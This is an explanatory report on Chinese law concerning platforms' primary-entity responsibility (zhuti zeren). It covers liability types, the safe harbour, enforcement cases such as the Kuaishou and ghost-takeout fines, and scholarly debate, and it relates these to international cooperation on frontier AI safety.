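# Chinese legal theories of platform responsibility and international cooperation on frontier AI safety

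## Background: how Chinese law makes companies answerable

Chinese law leaves much of the policing of the internet to internet companies. Platforms, which are companies whose online services host other people's content or connect buyers and sellers, must remove unlawful posts, verify sellers' identities and report serious problems to the authorities. Since 2022, Chinese regulators have extended this approach to recommendation algorithms, synthetic video and chatbots. These duties rest on the concept of primary-entity responsibility (主体责任, *zhuti zeren*), an organisation's duty to manage the risks of its own operations and answer to the regulator for doing so. Chinese legal scholars disagree about what justifies the duty, how far it reaches, and whether a company that neglects it should also be liable when a victim sues.

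The dispute now matters internationally. Misuse or failure of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could cause very large-scale harm across borders. Governments that want common safety rules for these models need to know what each country, including China, can legally require of its own companies.

### One word, two meanings

The word *zeren* (责任) gives foreign readers the most trouble. In *法律责任论* ("On Legal Liability"), the legal theorist Zhou Yongkun (1991) distinguished two basic senses. The first is a duty, such as a doctor's or a factory director's *zeren*, or the burden of proof, which in Chinese is literally the *zeren* of producing evidence. The second is what a person has to bear for failing in that duty, as when the state pursues the *zeren* of an official who neglected his post.

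The sentence 平台承担信息安全责任, "the platform bears *zeren* for information security", can be read in both senses. In the first, the platform must hire security staff, test its systems and report leaks, and a platform that does none of this is in breach even if no data has been stolen. In the second, the platform must pay compensation or a fine after data has leaked, so a careless platform that has had no leak owes nothing. In English, it helps to call the duty "responsibility" and the consequence "liability".

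Translators have to choose between "responsibility" and "liability" for the Chinese word *zeren*, and sometimes they use both in the same provision. Article 12 of the old Tort Liability Law, which the Civil Code has since replaced, covered cases where several people separately cause a single harm. In Private Law Theory's *English Translation of Tort Liability Law of P. R. China 2009* (2021), the extent of each person's "responsibility" determines the "liability" each one bears, but the Chinese text uses *zeren* for both.

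Zhou thought duty and liability differed in more than name. A duty corresponds to someone's right, which the holder can waive, whereas liability corresponds to state power, and an agency that simply waives it neglects its own job. Performing a duty also requires the person who owes it to act, but the state can enforce a liability without that person's cooperation, for instance by taking money from an account. Sun Xiaoxia (1994), in *公、私法责任分析* ("An Analysis of Public-Law and Private-Law Liability"), instead distinguished between two meanings of the word: the relation in which one party is answerable to another, and the form that answering takes. Yu Jun and Zhu Xinli (2010), in *法律责任概念的形式构造* ("The Formal Structure of the Concept of Legal Liability"), still described the concept as a matter of long-running dispute. So when two Chinese authors disagree about a platform's *zeren*, they may mean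 different things by the word.

### Civil, administrative and criminal liability

Liability in the second sense comes in three kinds, and different institutions enforce each.

Civil liability is between private parties. The injured person sues in a people's court, and the usual result is compensation or an order to stop. Sun argued that private law should aim for these remedies, that punishment belongs to public law, and that Chinese law had blurred the two, perhaps because imperial law never separated civil from criminal justice. Some overlap remains by design. For example, a court can award punitive damages against a seller who uses an AI imitation of a celebrity to defraud buyers.

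Under administrative liability, a company answers to a regulator, which can issue warnings, impose fines or order a service to close. A company can often be liable even if no one was harmed, just as, in Zhou's example, a driver without a seat belt breaks the law whether or not anyone gets hurt. In July 2026, the internet regulator announced that the first phase of one campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and had removed over six million pieces of unlawful information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly AI bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree.

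Criminal liability is the most severe of the three kinds. Police investigate, state prosecutors (the procuratorates) bring charges, and courts convict. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged 4,739 people in 2025 in cases related to data-security breaches. In January 2026, a court heard the appeal in the first Chinese case in which providers of an AI service received criminal sentences over pornographic content, according to Merits & Tree. A single incident can lead to all three kinds of liability at once.

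Civil liability depends heavily on who has to prove what. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* describes the three standards in the Civil Code. Under ordinary fault liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault, while under presumed-fault liability, the defendant must prove that it was not. Under no-fault liability, fault is irrelevant. Presumed-fault and no-fault liability apply only where a statute specifically provides for them.

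Under Chinese law, whether a victim must prove fault depends on which rule applies. If a phone battery explodes, the manufacturer pays for the injury however careful it was, because product liability is no-fault. If a shop's customer records leak, the shop must show that it was not at fault, because the Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real lawyer, no statute sets a special standard, so the lawyer must show that the company breached its duty of care, meaning that it failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. This is hard to prove when only the company can inspect how the system works.

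### Who makes the rules, and which ones bind

The National People's Congress, the national legislature, meets in full session once a year, and its Standing Committee legislates in between. The Supreme People's Court is the highest court. It reports to the Congress and cannot strike down a statute. Most rules specific to AI come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which also runs algorithm filing (the registration of certain algorithms) and is also an office of the Communist Party. The State Administration for Market Regulation covers product quality, consumer protection and competition. In February 2026 it published five model cases of unfair competition involving AI, as Merits & Tree noted. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the technical standards.

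These bodies issue documents with very different legal force. The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks laws, regulations and rules, but not every document a company will encounter.

| Document | Who makes it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone; only the Constitution ranks higher |
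| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council, the central government | Binds everyone; ranks below statutes |
| Ministry rule (部门规章) | One or more ministries or agencies | Binds the companies it covers; ranks below statutes and regulations |
| Judicial interpretation (司法解释) | Supreme People's Court | Binds all courts; a judge can rest a judgment on it |
| Judicial policy opinion (意见) | Supreme People's Court | No binding force; lower courts generally follow it |
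| Technical standard (标准) | TC260 drafts it, the national standards body issues it | Mandatory if its number begins with GB, voluntary if with GB/T |
| Experts' draft law (专家建议稿) | A team of scholars | None |

China has no comprehensive AI statute. Its existing statutes contain little on AI, and most of the detail is in ministry rules. *汉坤专递* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Han Kun, lists seven main AI instruments under the cybersecurity, data-security and personal-information statutes. Six are in force, from the algorithm rules of March 2022 to the July 2026 measures on AI companions, and one is still a draft.

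According to China Justice Observer, rules of different ministries rank equally, so no ministry can overrule another, and they often issue rules jointly. For example, eight agencies jointly issued the 2026 rules on marketing financial products online, more than four years after the first public draft. Bodies above the ministries can check their rules through "recording and review", in which lower bodies file their rules with higher ones, which can object. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) describes this procedure as the mechanism that enforces the hierarchy.

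A regulator can fine a company for breaking a ministry rule, but a judge cannot base a judgment on that rule when a victim brings a civil case. The judgment must rest on a statute, a regulation or a judicial interpretation, though the judge can use the rule in the reasoning, for example as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Much of the scholarly argument about platforms concerns how breaking a rule relates to being at fault.

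The Supreme People's Court issues both judicial interpretations and judicial opinions, which are easy to confuse. An interpretation must go through the court's Adjudication Committee, its highest decision-making body, and must take one of five forms, which include "interpretation" and "reply" but not "opinion", according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *Provisions of the Supreme People's Court on the Judicial Interpretation Work* (2021). Susan Finder, who has long written about the court, calls an opinion "a policy document, without the force of law" in a passage that Blackstone Today (2020) reproduced.

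The Supreme People's Court's 24-article Opinions on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026, create no new law but carry weight in practice. They make ordinary fault the default basis of liability for AI harms. China Justice Observer's *Knowing Judicial Documents in China* (2020) rates judicial documents of this kind "highly persuasive" for courts nationwide. The court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily, reported in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) ("Technology Is Not an Exemption Card") that the Adjudication Committee went through the draft word by word, so a lower-court judge who ignored the Opinions would be taking a risk.

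### The safe harbour in the Civil Code

Articles 1194 to 1197 of the Civil Code set out when a platform is liable for what its users do. The basic rule, in Article 1194, is that users and platforms are each liable for their own wrongs.

Suppose a user of a video site falsely claims that a dentist, Ms Li, has lost her licence. By the time she finds the video, cancelled appointments have cost her 10,000 yuan. She sends the site a notice with her real identity and preliminary evidence, in this case a copy of her valid licence. Under Article 1195, the site must pass the notice on to the user and promptly take necessary measures, such as deleting the video. If it does, the safe harbour applies, so the site owes her nothing and she can recover the 10,000 yuan only from the user. If the site instead leaves the video up for another two weeks and she loses a further 30,000 yuan, it is jointly liable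 with the user for the 30,000, because that additional harm occurred after the notice.

Under Article 1196, the user can contest the removal by sending the site a declaration, with evidence, that the video is true. The site does not have to decide who is telling the truth. It forwards the declaration to Ms Li and must restore the video if she neither complains to the authorities nor sues within a reasonable time.

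Under Article 1197, a platform loses the safe harbour if it knew, or should have known, about an infringement and did nothing. Chinese lawyers call this the red-flag rule because the infringement is as obvious as a red flag. If the site's editors had seen Ms Li's licence in the public register and still put the video on the front page, they could not wait for her notice before acting, and the site would be jointly liable for the whole 40,000 yuan.

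All four articles assume that a user posts the content. A chatbot writes the text itself, so the notice rule applies to it only by analogy. *以人为本智能向善* ("People-Centred, Intelligent and Good"), published in People's Court Daily in 2026, explains that the Supreme People's Court has accepted that analogy for AI output that harms someone's reputation or privacy, though it is harder to say whether the court should have.

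### How scholars take part, and how far they can disagree

Scholars in China sometimes draft laws themselves, either at a government office's request or on their own initiative. Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led a team that produced a personal-information bill in 2005 at a government office's request. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), the project then stalled for years, and little of its text appears in the law that took effect in 2021. Another team from the academy published a model AI law in August 2023, with a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit. The model law has no legal force, but it is an early sign of what some influential people would like a statute to contain.

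Consultation is the more routine channel. The group that drafted the 2026 Opinions began work in 2025 and heard from local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government departments. After publication, professors explain the document in the official press. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, did so in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) ("Translating the Rules"), praising the Opinions for matching the standard of fault to the type of AI. Such commentary is good evidence of how officials want people to read a rule, but not of what the profession thinks of it.

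Open criticism exists, within limits. Zhou's 1991 article criticized the standard dictionary definition of legal liability, partly because it omitted the state from the list of those who can be liable. In a post excerpted by gwc (2019), Finder described a conference speaker who was very critical of the Supreme People's Court's habit of governing through documents other than interpretations. But the court's annual report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), affirms the Party's "absolute leadership" over its work, and a 2013 Party circular known as Document No. 9 named constitutional democracy among the ideas that officials should not let spread. A Chinese law journal will print an article arguing that platforms carry too heavy a burden, or that a ministry has exceeded its statutory powers, but is much less likely to print one arguing that the state should not control online speech at all. Critics also tend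 to express disagreement politely, as a proposal to "improve" a system or "clarify" its boundaries, so a reader who skips those passages will miss the argument.

It would also be a mistake to treat every Chinese rule as only the state's will. In *State, society, and market*, Chen and Xu argue that companies and the public help shape AI rules, using evidence from the protection of minors and content regulation. Their case is persuasive for those two areas, but they leave politically sensitive areas for separate study, and the state probably shares the least influence there.

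### Why this matters outside China

In July 2026 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Such agreements bind states, so they affect a company that trains models only when its own government makes the commitments a domestic legal duty and punishes companies that ignore it.

If several states agreed that every developer must test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, China would need a statute or a ministry rule to create the duty. A TC260 standard could define the test, and the Cyberspace Administration or another agency would have to check the results and penalise developers that skipped it. A judicial opinion could not create the duty, because it only guides courts in applying existing law. Nor could the safe harbour, which applies after someone has complained. The other states would need equivalent rules and enforcement,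 and each would want to know before signing whether the rest had them.

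## What primary-entity responsibility means and where it comes from

No Chinese statute defines primary-entity responsibility, and the word *zhuti* (主体) is ambiguous. It can mean "main part", so official English reports translate the phrase as "main responsibility", or "legal subject", so some legal translators use "entity responsibility". In practice, the phrase refers to the responsibility of the organisation that has to do a job itself, as opposed to the body that checks whether it has done so.

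### Party discipline, work safety and food

The Communist Party drew that contrast most plainly in November 2013, when its Central Committee divided anti-corruption work in two: 党委负主体责任，纪委负监督责任, "Party committees bear primary responsibility, discipline commissions bear supervisory responsibility". A provincial committee could no longer treat bribery as the discipline commission's job alone. If officials below it take bribes for years, the Party can discipline the committee's leaders for poor management, even if they took no bribes themselves.

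Officials had used the phrase about factories and mines before that. The State Council used it in its 2011 opinions on work safety, and the legislature wrote it into Article 3 of the Work Safety Law in 2014. Since a 2021 revision, Article 3 has paired 生产经营单位主体责任 ("the primary responsibility of production and business units") with 政府监管责任 ("the government's supervisory responsibility"). Internet regulators therefore had two models available, and the shared structure does not prove which one they copied. The contents of the duty suggest it was safety law. Under Article 21, the head of a company must set up a safety responsibility system, write operating rules, organise training, fund safety measures, look for hazards, prepare an emergency plan and report accidents promptly. A Chinese video site has nearly the same duties today, applied to unlawful content instead of accidents.

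The State Administration for Market Regulation's 2022 food safety rules, which have *zhuti zeren* in their title, require food companies to appoint safety officers who check for risks every day and review them every week. The head of the company must hear a report every month. The agency has since applied the same approach to platforms that sell other companies' food. At a meeting in September 2026, it told platform companies to tighten seller vetting, routine patrols and risk screening, according to China National Radio's *部分网络平台企业就食品安全接受行政指导* (2026) ("Platform Companies Receive Administrative Guidance on Food Safety").

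### The move to the internet

Internet companies had this duty before it had this name. The State Council's measures of 2000 already required commercial websites to have procedures for network and information security (Article 6, in China Daily's *Administration of Internet Information Services Procedures*) and to stop transmitting unlawful content when they found it. The name came from the top leadership. In April 2016 Xi Jinping told a meeting of officials and internet executives that websites should bear "primary responsibility" for managing online information while government departments strengthened supervision, in *在网络安全和信息化工作座谈会上的讲话* (2016) ("Speech at the Symposium on Cybersecurity and Informatisation"). Like the Party's formula and Article 3, his sentence pairs company responsibility with government supervision.

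The Cyberspace Administration then turned the phrase into rules, at first for news. In August 2016 it required news sites to appoint an editor-in-chief with overall responsibility for content, according to Marbridge Consulting's *China Announces New Requirements for Online News and Information Websites* (2016). A year later it issued rules for public accounts and chat groups, and in announcing them it blamed the spread of pornography, rumours and fraud on some providers' neglect of their "primary responsibility for management". Since 2020, Article 8 of the *网络信息内容生态治理规定* (2019) ("Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem") has required content platforms generally to "perform primary responsibility for managing information content".

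In September 2021 the Cyberspace Administration issued opinions on "further consolidating" platforms' primary responsibility for content. Their ten tasks include written community rules, catalogues of unlawful and unhealthy conduct, credit records for users, a chief-editor system, more human review and a regularly updated database of violations, according to Chinascope, which monitors Chinese official media. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog steps up regulation on online platform operators* (2021) also lists real-name registration and protection of minors. Ye (2021), in *China's cyberspace watchdog presses Internet platforms to vet their online content*, describes the opinions as further pressure on large technology companies, which would have to censor themselves and their users more strictly. Both descriptions are fair, because a platform's fraud controls and its political censorship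 belong to the same duty and are often handled by the same department.

The market regulator tried to extend the concept further in its draft guidelines of 29 October 2021, which were issued for comment and were not binding. *Guidelines for Implementing Entity Responsibilities of Internet Platforms* (Mok, 2021) lists the nine headings they set out for the largest platforms: fair competition, equal governance, an open ecosystem, data management, internal governance, risk assessment, risk prevention, security audits and the promotion of innovation. Risk assessment and security audits resemble the safety model. Fair competition and innovation do not, since a platform that shuts out a rival has not lost control of a risk in its own operations. If primary-entity responsibility covered all nine, it would mean little more than whatever the regulator wants from big companies.

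The important text for AI is Article 7 of the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. It requires providers to "implement primary responsibility for algorithm security" (落实算法安全主体责任) and lists what that involves: systems for reviewing how the algorithm works, ethics review, user registration, content review, data security and personal-information protection, countering telecom fraud, security assessment and monitoring, and handling security incidents. Providers must also publish their rules and have enough specialist staff and technical support for the scale of the service. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2021) translates the draft, which the Cyberspace Administration published less than three weeks before its opinions on content.

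Article 7 of the deep synthesis rules, which took effect in January 2023 and cover synthetic images, audio, video and text, nearly copies the earlier article. It refers to "information security" instead of "algorithm security", omits assessment and monitoring from the list, and adds that a provider must have "secure and controllable" technical safeguards. These two articles shifted the duty from the content users post, which platforms had to manage in 2016, to what a company's own system can make, such as the output of a face-swapping tool.

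The regulators clearly intend to continue in this direction. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* in December 2026 that platforms are the "first gate" of online governance and that some still value traffic over responsibility. His article, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026) ("Better Serving the Country and the People by Governing the Online Ecosystem"), describes governance as extending from information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents.

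### What a company has to do

The rules differ in wording from one service to another, but their requirements fit together as a sequence. A new short-video app with AI filters would have to work through roughly these steps:

1. **Appoint someone.** The 2020 content rules require a named head of content governance. A news service needs an editor-in-chief. The point is that the regulator knows whom to call, and whom to punish.
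2. **Write internal rules.** The company publishes its community rules and the main rules of its recommendation system, and sets procedures for its staff.
3. **Hire and train staff.** Their number must suit the size of the service. A draft revision of the 2000 measures, *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026) ("Measures for Internet Information Services, Draft Revision for Comment"), would specifically require companies to manage and train the people who review content.
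4. **Review before release.** Staff and software check posts, and the company also examines the algorithm itself, including its ethics.
5. **Monitor.** The company patrols the live service in real time, as well as answering complaints.
6. **Prepare for emergencies.** It needs a plan for attacks, leaks and sudden floods of unlawful content, and has to use it when they happen.
7. **Keep records.** The Cybersecurity Law sets a minimum of six months for network logs. The app must also record what unlawful content it removed and which users broke the rules.
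8. **Report.** The company tells the authorities when it finds unlawful content, and the 2020 rules also require an annual report on content governance.

Some algorithms also need filing with the Cyberspace Administration, and public generative AI services have rules of their own.

The visible steps platforms take depend on the current enforcement campaign. In 2026 regulators targeted group livestreams, in which teams of performers compete for viewers' paid gifts. By August they had dealt with more than 7,200 livestream rooms and 2,200 accounts, and each platform had made different changes, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入推进网络娱乐团播乱象整治工作* (2026) ("Regulator Presses On with Clean-up of Group Livestreams"). Douyin displayed the agency behind each account, Kuaishou refined its review standards, WeChat's video service added identity checks for performers who looked underage, and Bilibili removed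 scoring multipliers that encouraged viewers to spend. None of these measures appears in Article 7. Regulators use the general duty to ask for specific design changes without writing a new rule each time.

### What follows a failure

A regulator usually begins with a summons (约谈), a meeting at which it confronts executives with the problem. It can then order the platform to correct the problem by a deadline, issue a warning, criticise the platform publicly or fine it. In serious cases it can suspend part of the service, close the service or revoke a licence. It may take the first steps together. Xinhua's *破坏网络生态，微博、快手被查处* ("Weibo and Kuaishou Sanctioned for Damaging the Online Ecosystem") reports that when the two platforms filled their trending lists with celebrity trivia, the Beijing regulator summoned both, ordered corrections, issued warnings and required them to discipline the staff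 responsible. The stated ground was that they had failed to implement primary responsibility for content.

Fines under the ministry rules are small. A provider that breaks Article 7 of the algorithm rules, where no other law sets a penalty, faces at most 100,000 yuan. Under the 2017 rules on online news the range for a serious breach is 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, according to the Yinchuan internet regulator's list of its own powers. Larger fines need a statute. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the amounts for companies that fail to stop or remove unlawful content:

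| Finding | Fine on the company | Fine on responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Optional, 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | None |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| Especially serious impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |

Before the amendment the ceiling for the company was 500,000 yuan.

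Yet in February 2026 the Beijing regulator fined Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan. At about 10 p.m. on 22 December 2025, attackers had flooded the app, which has more than 400 million daily users, with pornographic livestreams. Kuaishou blamed a coordinated attack by "black and gray market" actors and suspended livestreaming (Caixin, *Kuaishou Halts Livestreams After Moderation Failure Floods Platform With Explicit Content*, 2025). The regulator found that the company had not promptly dealt with system vulnerabilities or acted immediately to stop the unlawful content (Cao, *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities*, 2026). It was the company's third penalty in six months, by Caixin's count (*Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown*, 2026).

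That fine is hard to explain because it is almost twelve times the new ceiling and 238 times the old one, which should have applied to an incident in December 2025. MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses* (2026) names the Cybersecurity Law and the Administrative Penalty Law as the legal basis. The regulator may have counted many streams as separate breaches, but that is a guess. A company calculating its exposure from the statute alone would have greatly underestimated it.

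In April 2026 the market regulator fined seven platforms, including Meituan, Pinduoduo, JD.com and Douyin, about 3.6 billion yuan over "ghost takeout", in which sellers with no licence or fixed premises appeared in the apps as ordinary shops. The sellers forged documents, borrowed other people's permits or invented addresses. The platforms had not checked food licences properly and had signed data-sharing agreements with services that passed orders on to other kitchens, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued administrative penalty decisions*. The investigation began with one consumer's complaint in Beijing and found more than 67,000 ghost cake shops, an official said in 澎湃新闻's *市监总局：7家电商平台“幽灵外卖”系列案共罚没35.97亿元* (2026) ("Regulator Fines Seven Platforms 3.597 Billion Yuan over Ghost Takeout"). The total averages about 54,000 yuan per shop. Fines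 under Article 131 of the Food Safety Law start at 50,000 yuan, so the regulator may have counted shop by shop, although the total also includes confiscated income.

It also fined the platforms' legal representatives and food safety executives a combined 19.69 million yuan, Cheng (2026) reports. Pinduoduo's food safety director had to pay 2.66 million, and the platforms could not register new cake shops for three to nine months, according to iTiger's *PDD Penalized for "Ghost Takeout" Violations*. Naming a person in charge matters here because a safety director who expects to be fined personally has a reason to argue with the sales department.

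Breaches can also lead to criminal punishment, but prosecutors rarely seek it. Since 2015 it has been a crime for a network service provider to refuse to perform its security duties, but generally only if it has also refused a regulator's order to correct the failure. Cheng Yiqiao (2026) notes in *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开* ("The Duty to Manage Information Network Security in Criminal Law") that scholars call the offence a "zombie clause". A company that apologises and complies, as Kuaishou did, is unlikely to have committed it.

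### Liability, social responsibility and the safe harbour

Whether a company has met its primary responsibility is a separate question from whether it is liable for a particular harm. Suppose the video site that hosted the false claim about Ms Li, the dentist, deleted it within an hour of her notice. It owes her nothing, but if it has no reviewers and no emergency plan, the Cyberspace Administration can still penalise it. If instead the site has excellent systems but one employee mislaid her notice for two weeks, it owes her 30,000 yuan, and the regulator may take no interest.

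A statute can impose both an administrative penalty and civil liability for the same failure. Under Article 131 of the Food Safety Law, a platform that fails to check a seller's licence faces a fine and, if consumers suffer harm, joint liability with the seller. The algorithm and deep synthesis rules contain no such clause, and because they are ministry rules, a court could not base a civil judgment on them anyway.

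The safe harbour is also part of civil liability. It generally lets a platform wait for a notice, but primary responsibility requires the platform to patrol and review content before anyone complains. In a defamation suit, a platform in China can rely on the notice rule much as a European one can. Foreign writers sometimes describe the Chinese system as strict liability for platforms, which is wrong for defamation but is roughly how the system can feel to a company hosting banned political content.

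Corporate social responsibility is harder to separate from primary responsibility, because officials so often mention the two together. Li Tao traces Chinese research on social responsibility to the 1980s, when foreign trade and multinational companies brought the idea in, and Li (2025) looks for a shift from "rigid regulation" to "soft constraint" in governing video platforms. Primary responsibility falls under rigid regulation. Official language lists the two separately. An official of the Cyberspace Administration spoke of "statutory responsibility and social responsibility" in Southern Metropolis Daily's *国家网信办答南都* (2026) ("The Cyberspace Administration Answers Nandu"), and Article 5 of the draft revision of the 2000 measures lists cybersecurity obligations and then social responsibility.

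A useful way to tell a legal duty from a social responsibility is to ask whether a platform can be penalized for not complying. The same official wants large platforms to give extra traffic to videos that explain the law, which is a social responsibility as long as nobody can fine a platform for declining. But Zhuang, in a single sentence, links enforcing primary responsibility to a larger role for platforms in spreading "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting and loyal content. Even if a platform's lawyers know where the legal duty ends, its executives may not want to rely on that limit, because they deal with Zhuang's staff regularly.

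### When the systems are in place and harm still occurs

Suppose a livestreaming company has done everything on the list. It has a security chief, thousands of trained reviewers, live monitoring and a rehearsed emergency plan. Attackers then exploit a previously unknown flaw and broadcast a video of a real killing. Staff cut the stream after four minutes, save the records and call the police. By then 100,000 people have watched, many of them children. Has the company failed in its primary responsibility?

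The company probably did not breach the wording of Article 7, which is about establishing systems and providing staff, because it did both. A regulator could reply that the article also requires providers to "implement" the responsibility and make the systems "sound" (健全), and that a sound system would have caught the flaw. No rule sets how many reviewers a provider needs or how fast it must act. Kong Xiangwen similarly criticizes the statutes in *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思* ("Public-Law Reflections on the Regulation of Platform Content") for being vague about both what counts as unlawful information and how far platforms must look for it.

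Two policy documents from September 2021 instead tie responsibility to results. The opinions on content expect platforms to "answer for the results" of how information appears (对信息内容呈现结果负责). Nine agencies used similar words in the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (translated by DigiChina, 2021), which give companies primary responsibility for the results of applying their algorithms. Read literally, both documents mean the company has failed, because the result was terrible. But neither can create a penalty, because under the Administrative Penalty Law only statutes, regulations and rules can.

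The statutes are less strict on the company than the slogans suggest. The Cybersecurity Law requires an operator to stop unlawful content on *discovering* it, so Yin Peipei (2018), in *网络安全行政处罚的归责原则* ("The Principle of Culpability in Cybersecurity Penalties"), argued that a penalty requires fault and that a company is not liable for content it did not or could not find. Yin also found that regulators ignored this in practice, partly because they were used to governing through campaigns. Since July 2021, Article 33 of the revised Administrative Penalty Law has given the argument firmer support. It bars a penalty where the party has enough evidence to prove that it was not at fault, unless a statute or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The livestreaming company therefore has a defence, but it must prove that it was not at fault, and its logs and rehearsal records become its most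 valuable evidence.

Food law has a more explicit version. Under Article 136 of the Food Safety Law, a retailer may escape punishment if it checked its supplies properly, did not know that a product was substandard and can name the supplier, though it must still compensate anyone the food hurt. The algorithm and deep synthesis rules contain no equivalent provision for platforms.

Neither of the big 2026 cases settles the matter. The Standard's *China fines Kuaishou over 17 million for failure to curb offensive content* reports that outsiders attacked Kuaishou, but the regulator punished the company for leaving vulnerabilities unrepaired and reacting slowly, and the company admitted that it had not responded fast enough. The harm still seems to have mattered, because it prompted the investigation and the regulator cited its severe impact to justify the size of the fine. In the other case,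 the food platforms had done even less of what the law required.

Sun Huichuan, the market regulator's food safety director, has gone further in one respect. His agency is giving platforms access to official electronic licences, and he said any lax check after this would be a knowing and deliberate violation, according to 澎湃新闻. That is reasonable for a platform that does not check licences, but it would be unfair to one that checked a genuine licence whose holder then let somebody else cook under it. An electronic licence proves that a shop has permission, but not who is cooking.

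Primary responsibility is therefore better read as a duty of conduct. A bad result is evidence of a breach, but the company may rebut that evidence. The courts have had few chances to decide how strong the rebuttal must be. Platforms have the right to sue over a penalty but seldom do, because the agency that fined them will continue to supervise them.

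## Why platforms should answer for others: the dispute among Chinese scholars

A mining company that has to prevent accidents is managing dangers its own work creates. Most of what a platform has to prevent is somebody else's doing, such as a forged restaurant licence or a pornographic livestream, so it takes an argument to make it the platform's responsibility. The usual argument in Chinese legal writing runs roughly like this:

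1. Platforms hold power over their users comparable to public power.
2. Whoever holds such power and profits from it should bear matching responsibility.
3. The state cannot police the traffic on platforms by itself.
4. So platforms should police it, and answer to the state if they fail.

Liu Quan (2020), a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, defended each step of the argument in *网络平台的公共性及其实现* ("The Public Character of Online Platforms and Its Realisation"). He also warned that it could lead to a system in which the government manages platforms and platforms manage users.

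### Private power

Liu borrowed Max Weber's definition of power, the chance of getting one's way in a social relationship even against resistance. By that definition, both companies and states can hold power. A platform writes rules that users must accept, punishes those who break them and settles disputes between buyers and sellers, which Liu compared to legislating, administering and judging. When he wrote, Alibaba's shopping site Taobao had more than ten sanctions, from warnings and lower search rankings to closing a seller's shop. Liu called this kind of power "private power" (私权力), which sounds the same in Chinese as "private right" (私权利).

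Platforms have abused this power. In *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制* ("The Legal Regulation of Platforms' Power to Punish"), Liu (2025) recounts how Alibaba withdrew promotional support from merchants who refused to sell exclusively on its site and pushed them down its search results. The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

Scholars disagree about where platforms get their power over users. Some, along with at least one Shanghai court, say the state authorised it by statute. Liu argues that if this were so, a banned user could sue the platform in administrative court, which no court allows. He also rejects the idea that agencies have entrusted their own power to platforms, because platforms would then have to punish users in the agency's name, and they punish in their own. He concludes that the power comes partly from users, who give up some of their rights when they accept the terms of service,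 and partly from the state, which imposes duties that a platform can perform only by controlling its users.

Liu himself concedes that the first source is weak, because users click "agree" without reading, cannot negotiate and often have no practical way to leave, so their consent justifies very little. His justification therefore rests mainly on the statutory duties, which brings him closer to the authorisation theory than he admits. Wan Fang (2023), in *网络直播营销平台监管权运行的困境及其破解* ("Difficulties in Livestream Platforms' Use of Supervisory Power"), simply lists the powers that the E-Commerce Law "grants" to platforms, including making rules (Article 32), managing merchants' deposits by agreement (Article 58) and resolving disputes (Article 63).

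Others doubt that the comparison with the state holds at all. Liu describes the view that a platform is only enforcing a contract when it punishes a seller. He rejects it because contract damages compensate a loss, whereas platform penalties keep order among millions of people. Pinduoduo, for example, made sellers of fakes pay ten times their sales, and a Shanghai court upheld the penalty partly because the money went to consumers.

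*《电子商务法》平台责任“管道化”问题及其反思* ("The E-Commerce Law Turns Platforms into Pipes"), an article in Beihang University's social science journal, raises a different objection, that the law has taken control away from platforms. It argues that platforms must act on notices of intellectual-property infringement with little room for their own judgement, and that they have lost a tool against fake praise and malicious complaints because they may not delete reviews. This is a fair point about platforms' freedom from state control, but it does little for sellers whose shops have disappeared from search results.

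Even if platforms hold something like public power, that does not mean they should use it more. Lawyers usually respond to public power by limiting it, so the argument needs a separate reason why this power creates a duty to police.

### Profit and the gatekeeper

Liu based his argument on a maxim of Chinese administration, the unity of power, responsibility and benefit (权责利相统一). He argued that because the platform designed the market and earns from it, the platform should keep the market safe. He called the platform a "gatekeeper" and said its responsibility is in essence primary-entity responsibility.

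The term "gatekeeper" comes from the American scholar Reinier Kraakman, who in 1986 analysed laws that hold a third party responsible because it can stop a wrong by withholding its cooperation. A platform can do this by refusing to list an unlicensed clinic. In *网络平台责任的理论与实践* ("The Theory and Practice of Platform Responsibility", 2018), Wei Lulu traced three stages in how lawmakers have treated gatekeepers. At first they largely left young platforms alone. Then they pressed platforms to use their technical control to screen content, beyond what the safe harbour required. More recently they have begun to regulate the gatekeeping itself, including the algorithms. Wei saw the E-Commerce Law of 2018 as a move from holding platforms responsible for their users' conduct towards holding them responsible for their own.

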